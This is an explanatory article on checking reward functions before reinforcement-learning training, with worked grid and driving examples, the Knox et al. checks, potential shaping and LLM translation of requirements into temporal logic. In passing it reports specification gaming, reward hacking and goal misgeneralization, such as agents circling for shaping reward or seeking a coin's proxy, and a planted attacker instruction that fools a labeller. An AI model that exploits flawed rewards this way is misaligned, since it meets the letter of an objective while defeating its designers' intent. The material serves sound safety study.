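# Checking a reward function against its written requirements before training

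## What it means for a reward to match its written requirement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Designers write the rule that assigns the score, and a training procedure searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo were trained this way, and companies use the method to train large language models. The reward nearly always stands in for a requirement that someone first stated in ordinary words, such as "reach the loading bay without hitting anyone", "answer the question correctly" or "send money only to people the customer named". The training procedure uses only the scores, not the requirement.

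Designers therefore need a way to check whether a reward matches its written requirement. The usual way is to train a system on the reward and watch what it does. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe this as common practice, based on anecdotal evidence, and found no formal documentation of how it is done. A check before training examines the reward itself, perhaps with a model of the environment or a few chosen sequences of events, without using a system trained on that reward. It avoids a training run and helps distinguish a bad reward from a learner that failed to optimise a good one, since both can lead to the same behaviour.

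### A grid with a goal and two pits

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a browser tool for teaching Q-learning, uses a five-by-five grid small enough to work through by hand. The learning system, or agent, starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right. Two pits and two wall cells lie between them.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here is the cell the agent occupies. An action is a choice available to the agent, in this case up, down, left or right. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. In this grid, taking the same action in the same state always has the same result. In most environments, the next state depends partly on chance, so a model of the environment has to give the probability of each possible next state.

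The reward function gives a number to each step of a trajectory. Jueng's default is +10 for the move that reaches the goal, −10 for a move into a pit, and −0.1 for any other move, including a bump against a wall. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the run. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The shortest safe route takes eight moves. The first seven have a reward of −0.1 each and the last has a reward of +10, so the return is 9.3.

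Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a trajectory with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At Jueng's setting of γ = 0.95, the seven penalties total −0.603, the reward of 10 on the eighth move is discounted to 6.983, and the safe route's return is 6.380. When chance is involved, a policy's value is its average return over the trajectories it may produce. The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest value.

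### Always, eventually, until

Suppose the requirement for this grid reads "get to the goal and never fall into a pit". To compare it with a reward, one first has to make it exact. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about time, and its most common form is linear temporal logic, or LTL. A formula that restates the requirement in such a language is a specification. Three operators do most of the work:

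- Always: "The agent is out of the pits at every moment."
- Eventually: "The agent stands on the goal at some moment."
- Until: "The agent reaches the goal at some moment, and it is out of the pits at every moment before that."

The grid's specification is "eventually goal, and always not pit". Without "eventually goal", an agent could satisfy it trivially by bumping against the outer wall forever, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction.

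"Until" is easy to misread. In everyday English, "stay out of the pits until you reach the goal" leaves open whether the agent ever reaches the goal, but in LTL "until" requires that it does. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had studied or used LTL. About half of one class of 57 students read "until" in the looser way, as did two of 29 researchers. Under that reading, the agent at the outer wall again meets the requirement without reaching the goal.

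A formula is true or false of a trajectory, but training selects a policy. The standard way to compare policies is to score each one by the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula, so the best policies under the specification are those with the highest probability. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) also uses this score. In the deterministic grid, every fixed policy scores either 0 or 1.

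### Five steps at which meaning can go missing

*Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system ends up doing. A finer division is useful for checking a reward function, because different tools apply to different gaps between these.

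1. From what people want to what they write. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in a post for DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective and misses the intended outcome, and they cite King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. His wish came true exactly as worded. Only people can repair a fault of this kind, though a check can put the consequences in front of them early.

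2. From the writing to a specification. Greenman and colleagues gave people English sentences and asked for the LTL formula. Students got 47% of their answers wrong in each of two rounds, and the researchers got 28% wrong. The commonest slip was a missing "always". Take the rule "once the alarm has sounded, the robot must stay still for good". The correct formula is "always (if alarm, then always still)". Leave out the inner "always" and the robot has to be still only while the alarm is sounding.

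3. From the specification to a reward. Here a verdict on a whole trajectory turns into a number for each step, and somebody has to choose the numbers. Some requirements also depend on what happened earlier, which a reward that looks only at the present step cannot register; a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that remembers progress and pays accordingly, supplies the memory.

4. From the symbols to sensors or code. The formula speaks of "pit", and something has to decide when "pit" is true. That something is the labelling function. In the grid it is a lookup table with two entries. On a robot it may be a camera and a classifier, and Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, point out that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect labelling function, which real sensors and AI models rarely provide.

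5. From the reward to the policy that training finds. The reward may be right and the learner may still go wrong.

The labelling gap deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a correct formula can still reward the wrong behaviour if actions are mislabelled. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) trained language-model agents using a written security policy. A compiler turned the policy into rules, and a program applied them to every action the agent took. The basic reward is task success minus a penalty for each forbidden action. Some rules depend on whether the user authorised an action, which the program has to infer from the conversation and the account records. It can mistake an attacker's planted instruction for an authorised one, for instance when the attacker's chosen payee already appears in the account history. It also made the opposite error, since 26 of the 71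 successful runs counted as containing a forbidden action involved a change the user had requested. Each rule includes the policy sentence it enforces, so a wrong refusal can be traced to a particular clause.

When a language model does the labelling, its labels can be tested against human judgements. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared a model's safety judgements with human labels on the same answers, before any training, to learn in which direction the model errs. If it errs in only one direction, a policy trained on its labels can exploit only errors in that direction.

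No such test can detect the last gap, between the reward and the trained policy. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, showed that a system can competently pursue a wrong goal even though its specification was correct, because the wrong goal also led to good performance in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a standard case in which a game-playing agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Inspecting the reward function would not have revealed the problem, because the function contained no error. Checks before training can cover only the wording, the formula, the numbers and the labels.

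Training a policy on a reward function, or confirming that code runs, does not directly check whether the reward matches its written requirement. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, describes Eureka, a system in which a language model writes candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate and ranks the candidates by how well those policies do the task. This tests the reward against the task only through training, so a poor score may be due to the learning algorithm rather than the reward. The survey also covers Code-as-Monitor, in which a model writes code to monitor a robot. Code-as-Monitor tests beforehand that the code runs, but code that runs can still enforce the wrong rule.

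### Three strengths of match

"The reward matches the requirement" can mean three things of very different strength.

The most demanding standard is that the reward function and its written requirement rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions do this in a given environment with a given discount γ exactly when they differ only by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive constant. The second, called potential shaping, assigns a fixed number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at every step. This preserves the order because the additions cancel along a trajectory except at the ends. The third moves reward among the possible next states of an action without changing the average.

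Comparing two reward functions number by number therefore reveals very little about whether they rank policies in the same order. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking identical. If a reward is instead scaled down to almost zero, it and its negation have nearly equal values but rank policies in the opposite order.

A weaker match compares only the best policies. A reward is faithful if every best policy under the reward is also a best policy by the requirement. Alur and colleagues base their definition of a sound translation from specifications to rewards on this condition. They require it to hold for any transition probabilities in the environment, which discounting makes impossible for some very simple goals. A faithful reward may make only some of the acceptable policies optimal. The grid's reward, for example, ranks eight-move routes above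 longer ones that satisfy the formula just as well.

A reward doesn't have to make every acceptable policy a best policy, which is useful because sometimes no reward can do so without also making an unacceptable policy best. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two choices to make and two actions for each, where the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action both times. Any reward on single steps that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too. But a reward that is lower for the second action at both points has a single best policy, which is to take the first action twice, and that policy is acceptable.

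Faithfulness does not constrain how a reward function ranks the policies below the best one. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains a goal and a fire. Someone who specifies only the best policy has not said whether walking into the fire is worse than idling at the start. This matters because training does not always find the best policy.

The weakest match is agreement on a chosen set of trajectories. The checker picks some, ranks them by the requirement, computes their returns and compares. This needs no model of the environment and no solving, which is its great attraction, but it does not even imply that the reward is faithful. Suppose a typing error in the pit grid gives one of the two pits +20 in place of −10:

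- Checked: eight moves to the goal return 6.38 and four moves into the correct pit return −8.86, which is the right order.
- Unchecked: four moves into the mistyped pit return 16.86, so the best policy jumps in.

### When a pit pays

Jueng deliberately makes much the same edit as a classroom exercise, changing the reward for both pits together. The agent then learns to end its run in a pit.

Because the grid is small and its rules are known, value iteration can compute the best policy before any agent is trained. It sets each cell's value to that of the best move out of it, which is the move's reward plus γ times the value of the cell it leads to, and repeats this over the whole grid until the values stop changing. A cell one move from the goal has the value 10. Two moves away the value is −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4, three moves away it is 8.83, then 8.289, then 7.774, and at the start, eight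 moves away, it is 6.380.

Jueng searched numerically for the pit reward at which the best policy changes and found 7.774, which is the value of a cell five moves from the goal. The numbers match because, after three moves along one of the shortest routes, the agent is beside a pit and still five moves from the goal. It can take the pit's reward immediately or continue toward the goal, and continuing is worth 7.774.

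| Pit reward | Return of the shortest path into a pit | Return of the shortest path to the goal | Best policy | What training found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | goal | pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | pit | pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

With +20, the reward is wrong, and the agent learned to do what it favours. With +5, the reward still favours the goal, but the agent failed to learn to reach it. The pits are closer to the start than the goal is and they end the run, so the agent seldom got far enough for the goal's higher value to influence its early moves. Anyone who watched only the trained agents would see them plunge into the pits in both cases. Jueng admits to having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward.

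In the terms above, the +5 reward is faithful, since its best policies reach the goal and avoid the pits. But the edit changed how worse outcomes rank. An agent that wanders forever collects −0.1 per move, a discounted total of −2. Falling into a pit ranks below wandering under the original reward, at −8.86, but well above it under the edited one, at 4.00. A check for faithfulness alone would have passed the edited reward, yet the agents that didn't learn a best policy ended up in pits, which the requirement forbids. Jueng blames the learner first, which seems fair, but the edit also greatly raised the return for falling into a pit.

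Whether a reward function matches its requirement also depends on the discount factor, so the check needs both. With γ = 0.5, the value five moves from the goal drops to about 0.44, and a pit reward of +5 is then enough to make falling into the pit the best policy.

Exact solutions of this kind settle the question, but they are rarely available because they need a model that is both known and small. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the related methods it reviews all assume a finite model, fully known in advance. Size is a problem because, as *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes, the number of states may grow exponentially with the number of components or variables. Adding one on/off switch to the grid doubles its 25 states to 50, since the switch can be on or off for each cell. Ten switches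 make 25,600 states, and sixty-two make more than 10²⁰. That is roughly the number of positions in backgammon, which TU Chemnitz's lecture slides *TD-Gammon*, about the backgammon program of that name, describe as too many for any lookup table.

Engineers have ways to raise this limit. For example, model checkers, which compute the probability that a system satisfies a formula, can merge states that behave identically without changing the probability of any LTL formula. Even so, *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) calls the size of the state space a long-standing bottleneck and reports that performance drops sharply once the model no longer fits in memory. A car in traffic is harder to check than backgammon because its position and speed vary continuously and nobody has the true probabilities of what the other drivers will do.

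## Published driving rewards put through eight checks on paper

Anyone can imagine two drives and add up the rewards for each, even though nobody can compute an exact solution for real traffic, as value iteration does for the pit grid. Knox and colleagues used such sums for much of their study of driving rewards, which they posted in April 2021 and published in revised form in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The study covers 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for cars, including every one the team had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue. They examined ten of these closely and wrote to the researchers behind them for details missing from the papers.

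Knox and colleagues set out eight checks. They first treated failing four of them as a fault in the reward, and failing the other four as a warning that calls for a closer look. In the journal version, they changed missing outcomes from a warning to a fault.

| Check | Question | Failure means (2021) | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless? | fault | 13 of 19 use shaping; none of the 8 examined closely gives a guarantee |
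| Ordering | Do people and the reward rank two drives the same way? | fault | 7 of 9 rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving break even with staying parked? | fault | 9 of 9 accept more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes | Does some bad habit of the trained policy raise its return? | fault | one mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something people care about? | warning | 10 of 10 |
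| Redundant terms | Do two terms count the same outcome? | warning | no count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward until the agent looked good? | warning | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit the reward, discount, ending conditions or time step? | warning | 9 of 10 |

Six of the eight checks need only the reward, a full description of the task and some imagined drives. The loophole check starts from the behaviour of a trained policy, and the trial-and-error check concerns how the designers worked.

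### A crash halfway or a parked car

The ordering check compares the returns of two trajectories that all reasonable people would rank the same way. If A is worse than B, the return G(A) must be lower than G(B), and a single pair in the wrong order reveals a fault in the reward function. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presumed that no stakeholder would choose the certain crash, so G(crash) should be lower than G(idle).

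They added up the rewards without discounting and made generous assumptions about the driving: no avoidable penalties before the crash, a speed that earns a high reward, and a 1 km route if a paper gave too little information to calculate the length. Collisions cannot happen in one of the ten tasks, which leaves nine rewards to test. Seven of the nine had the wrong order. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, which the team agreed not to judge by real-world standards.

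The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, shows how this happens. As Knox and colleagues report it, the reward pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 when the car moves fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for a total wreck. A car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres therefore has a return of

500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501,

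while the parked car has 0. The whole collision term is worth a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

Another reward, from 2020, goes wrong mostly in how it scores a parked car. It subtracts 50 for a collision, 50 for running out of time, and a further amount at every step the car is below its target speed. The crash scores 174.8 and staying parked scores −3,711.2. The collision penalty would have to rise from 50 to more than 3,900 for crashing to score lower than staying parked. This is hard to see from the list of terms, since both penalties look sensible on their own.

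In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls comparing such pairs the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. It also takes less effort than almost any other method.

### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can have the order right and still make reckless driving worthwhile. Real policies do not crash for certain; they crash sometimes, and the designer has to decide how often is acceptable. Utility theory offers a way to read that decision off the numbers. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability p at which the middling outcome for certain is worth exactly as much as a gamble between the other two:

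G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point. A policy at that point completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. Each completed trip covers the whole route and each crash half of it, so

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

A policy that averages more than this distance between crashes has a higher expected return than a parked car, so the distance is the worst safety record at which the reward still favours driving.

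Suppose a trip is 10 km long and the reward is +1 per kilometre, +10 on arrival and −20 for a crash. Staying parked returns 0, arriving returns 10 + 10 = 20, and crashing halfway returns 5 − 20 = −15. The reward ranks these outcomes correctly. But driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of completing a trip, p, is only 15/35, or about 0.43. That is three completed trips for every four crashes, or (0.75 + 0.5) × 10 = 12.5 km per crash.

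For this reward to require N kilometres per crash, the crash penalty must be 2N − 5. For one crash per million kilometres, the penalty must be 1,999,995, or about two million. Few people would guess such a large penalty when the reward for arriving is 10.

The two published rewards that passed the ordering check did badly on this one. One, from 2018, is for crossing an intersection and gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for sitting still until the 20-second limit and 0.8 for success. These returns give p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash, and a break-even distance of 0.11 km.

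The strictest of the nine comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It penalises a collision by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Its break-even distance is 1.02 km per crash. (The journal prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term, but the published distance follows from the correct figure of about −2,342.)

For comparison, the team estimated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers by taking the US rate for 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplying it by 37. LeTS-Drive's reward would still favour driving by a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers. That ratio implies that the teenagers crash about once every 2,000 km. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, so they understate how often people crash, but they are very unlikely to do so by a factor of 2,000.

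One reason to keep crash penalties low is that a policy early in training crashes often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn, correctly, that its own driving isn't worth the risk, and then never move. In the 10 km example with the two-million penalty, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of about −200,000 per trip, while a parked car gets 0.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the requirement with the teaching method. A learner needs less leniency as its driving improves, but the acceptable risk of a crash on a real road stays the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small crash penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The check then applies to the final reward. The reply seems right in principle, but the team did not train a car this way and lists a demonstration as future work.

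Training software can also shrink a large penalty. Some learning algorithms clip each reward to a narrow range such as −1 to 1, and Knox lists clipping among the traps. Clipping reduces the two-million penalty to 1, so the crash halfway returns 5 − 1 = 4 and again ranks above the parked car.

Discounting can also make the penalty for a distant crash negligible. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward loses 90% of its weight in 23 seconds. If the car in the example crashes five minutes after setting off, the two-million penalty is discounted to about 0.00000016 at the start, while the reward for the first kilometre, one minute away, is discounted to 0.0024. Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to the learner and not as part of the task, so they leave it out of their sums. The sums are therefore worth repeating with the clipping and discount that the learner will use.

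### Hints that change the task

Reward shaping means rewarding the learner for behaviour that the designer expects to help. It's tempting in driving because the outcome may be minutes or hours away, so it's hard for the learner to work out which early action mattered. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used it, thought two more were debatable and found no shaping in the other four. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep their distance or steer straight, and one penalised changing lanes.

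Each of these usually goes with good driving, but it is easy to imagine cases where it doesn't. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The racing paper reports that its cars missed the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward function rewarded. Of the eight closely examined papers with shaping, it was the only one to discuss the ill effects of shaping, and none of the eight kept the shaping terms separate from the true objective.

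Real outcomes can also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, even out of danger. But people do want to save fuel, and a correctly weighted penalty would be far too small to outweigh a collision. Lane-centring is different because nobody wants it for its own sake, so a policy gets worse if it sacrifices any real outcome to stay closer to the centre of the lane.

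Potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies, avoids such trades. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that no other form of shaping is safe without further assumptions about the task. With Φ(s) as the number assigned to state s, the addition for a move from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

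[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero wherever a run can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). The returns of all trajectories from the same start then change by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

The condition about endings is easy to get wrong. In a version of the earlier 10 km trip, passengers care only about arriving (+10) and not crashing (−20). To help the learner, the designer sets Φ to minus the number of kilometres remaining, without discounting. Each kilometre of progress then adds 1, just as a flat bonus of +1 per kilometre would, but the two differ at the end of the run, where Φ must jump to zero.

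| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Break-even distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | −20 | 0 | 10 | 25 km per crash |
| With a flat +1 per km | −15 | 0 | 20 | 12.5 km per crash |
| With potential shaping, Φ = 0 at every ending | −10 | 10 | 20 | 25 km per crash |

The flat bonus halves the break-even distance because it adds 10 to the successful drive, 5 to the crash and nothing to the parked car. Potential shaping adds 10 to all three, partly by giving +5 at the moment of the crash, on top of the −20, and +10 to the parked car when time runs out. A programmer might well mistake those two rewards for errors and delete them, which would make the shaping unsafe.

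Progress is arguably a real outcome and not just a hint, and Knox and colleagues include it in their list of things a driving reward should measure. But they are uneasy about rewarding it per kilometre. A car that always stops halfway makes as much progress on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they would much rather use the one that cancels.

A reviewer can check code for the safe form without training anything:

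- The shaping should be a separate function that calls the same Φ on the state before the move and the state after it.
- Its γ should be the γ used in training.
- Φ should return zero at every ending, including crashes and time-outs.
- On randomly generated runs, the discounted shaping rewards should add up to −Φ(s₀).

Another quick test is to add up the shaping rewards over a drive around the block. With γ = 1, they must total zero over any closed loop, so a bonus for approaching the goal fails if there is no equal penalty for moving away. Knox adds that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner stores a separate value for every state, which a neural network does not do.

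### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

The loophole check begins when trained policies keep doing something unwanted. The designer takes a trajectory that contains the behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them through tuning. The racing cars' tendency to stay near the centre of the track was a mild case.

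The same comparison works on imagined behaviour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a reward, written by a language model, that gave +0.02 for each forward step in DoorKey, a grid puzzle with a locked door. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle in only about 5% of attempts. Fifty steps in a circle add up to a full point, so anyone who knew the time limit and the reward for finishing could have found the loophole by multiplying 0.02 by the number of steps allowed and comparing the two rewards.

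An outcome that the reward leaves out has a weight of zero. If a reward counts progress but not comfort, hard acceleration and braking go unpenalised. To look for such gaps, Knox and colleagues listed eight things to check for: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They judged that all ten rewards missed at least one item, but they concede that the exercise is highly subjective. For example, one reward penalised acceleration, which covers part of passenger comfort but not a passenger's fright when the car brakes safely but late.

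Counting an outcome twice is a lesser problem, and the team treat it only as a warning. A reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills penalizes a dented bumper twice. Neither term can be removed outright, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The solution is to split the collision penalty into its parts and drop the part that the repair penalty already covers.

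### Tuning until it works

All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained an agent, disliked something about its driving, changed the reward weights and trained again. This risks fitting the reward to one algorithm, one training length and one set of roads.

Booth, Knox and colleagues tested that worry in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

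The team trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents fed themselves, first with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. How well a reward works with one discount factor is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works with another.

They also gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for the task. They then used value iteration to find the best policy under each reward, which ruled out a poor learning algorithm as the cause of any failure. That policy was wrong for 17% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, and for 53% when they were in opposite corners. Testing only on the easier layout would have missed many of the faulty rewards.

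Most of the faults arose because participants didn't add up the reward over a whole run. In 83% of the sessions, the participant ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever without eating, which earns 0.3 a step, or 60 over the whole run, even though the ranking looks reasonable. An ordering check that included "drinks forever" would have exposed the fault.

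Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. A designer may tune a separate shaping function this way, because tuning it is part of teaching the agent. Also, if watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task requires, the reward should change to match.

The last check is for an incomplete description, which matters because the calculations depend on the missing details. Only one of the ten papers fully gave its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step. With a 20-second limit, the intersection reward breaks even at one crash per 110 metres. The same paper also uses a 60-second limit for intersections with a blocked view. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, sitting still then loses 3 points instead of 1, and the break-even distance falls to 47 metres. A longer limit increases the penalty for waiting, so a car can crash more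 often and still score as well as one that sits still.

Sisask (2026) still ran into this problem in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* when trying to copy the reward of an earlier system, Gigaflow. The Gigaflow article contradicts itself about stop lines, so Sisask could not be sure the copy matched.

### What three drives cannot reveal

Suppose the designer of the 10 km trip raises the crash penalty to two million, so that the reward passes the ordering check and requires a million kilometres per crash, but the code mistakenly gives +1 for each kilometre driven instead of each kilometre nearer to the destination. The crash, the parked car and the successful trip still have the same returns, because none of them includes a detour. But a car that circles the block for 21 km gets a return of 21, more than the 20 for a successful trip, and it can keep circling. Someone checking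 the reward on paper will find this error only if they think of a car that drives and never arrives.

The reward also has no term for red lights or for forcing a cyclist off the road without touching them. People will find these gaps by comparing outcomes only if they think to include those cases. The ordering check also works only on pairs whose order people agree on. Few would dispute that parking is better than crashing, but many would disagree about how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard stop.

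*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of driving rewards, found no comprehensive way to validate a reward function other than these checks. It described the checks as hard to carry out, and called it impractical to establish by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It proposed starting from software that already generates dangerous traffic scenarios. This would supply trajectories nobody had thought of, but someone would still have to judge which of them are bad.

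Scoring unlikely trajectories can reveal flaws in a reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two movement scripts by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned comparable reward. Scoring a script requires no training, so the designers could have run this test before training any policies if they had thought of hopping backwards.

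### Rewards written since 2025

The percentages in the original study describe papers that are now six to nine years old, but the same calculations work on newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses +25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car earns nothing, driving breaks even at two arrivals for every five vehicle collisions, or three arrivals for every five people hit. The latter is one person hit per 1.1 route lengths. The car also earns reward for speed and progress at each step before it crashes, so the reward function tolerates even more crashes than these figures suggest. These calculations leave out any separate constraint on risk, which safe reinforcement learning often uses.

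Sisask's reward adds 0.25 for each waypoint, a marker along the route, and subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1. Even at C = 1, the most cautious setting, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts only 2. On these two terms alone, a car that passes nine waypoints and then crashes scores higher than one that never moves, so the reward fails the ordering check. Some of this is deliberate, because the weights are randomized to fill the simulated roads with different kinds of driver. The check assumes that a reward describes good driving, which a simulated bad driver's reward need not do, but that doesn't explain the failure at the most cautious setting.

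Language models now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers 14 such methods, including Eureka and CARD. CARD screens new rewards before training by testing whether they rank successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones, which automates the ordering check. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the subject of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), extends that check by scoring how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. Other methods go straight to training. *RDA* (2026) needs a full training run for every candidate reward and leaves automatic fault-finding before training to future work.

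*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns the checks into a method for writing the reward. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". This removes many hints about how to drive. The designer then chooses a measurement for each objective and draws a diagram of which measurements cause which. An algorithm picks the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for all of them, which removes double counting. Because this step lets a cause stand in for its effects, the reward measures the wrong thing if the diagram omits another cause.

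The weights come from a series of "would you rather" questions about pairs of invented trajectories. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would rank the pair the other way. The method chooses pairs for which either answer would eliminate a large share of the remaining sets, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms. The ordering check is therefore built into the design, and the designer doesn't have to think up the pairs.

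The invented trajectories, however, consist only of the measurements already chosen. In their driving example, Shi and Knox measure collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that knocks over a cyclist at walking pace would barely change either measurement. No question in the series could reveal this, because the drive's recorded measurements would be almost the same as those of a safe one.

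## Fifteen written requirements translated into logic by language models

When people compare drives on paper, they have to judge every pair themselves. Once someone restates a requirement in temporal logic, a program can check whether any trajectory meets it, and a designer can derive a reward from the formula. But few engineers can write temporal logic, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it for them.

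In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six general-purpose models 15 requirements from seven real software documents, with two solved examples in the prompt. Each model translated each requirement five times, in separate sessions so that no attempt could influence the next. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any with the right meaning, whatever its form. About three quarters of the formulas were right.

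| Model | Right on a single attempt (pass@1) | Right at least once in five (pass@5) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n attempts were right, the estimate is

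pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a requirement with two right answers in five, pass@1 is 0.4, pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 and pass@5 is 1. The last figure is flattering, because somebody still has to pick out the right formula from the five. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore consider pass@1 the most relevant figure for industry.

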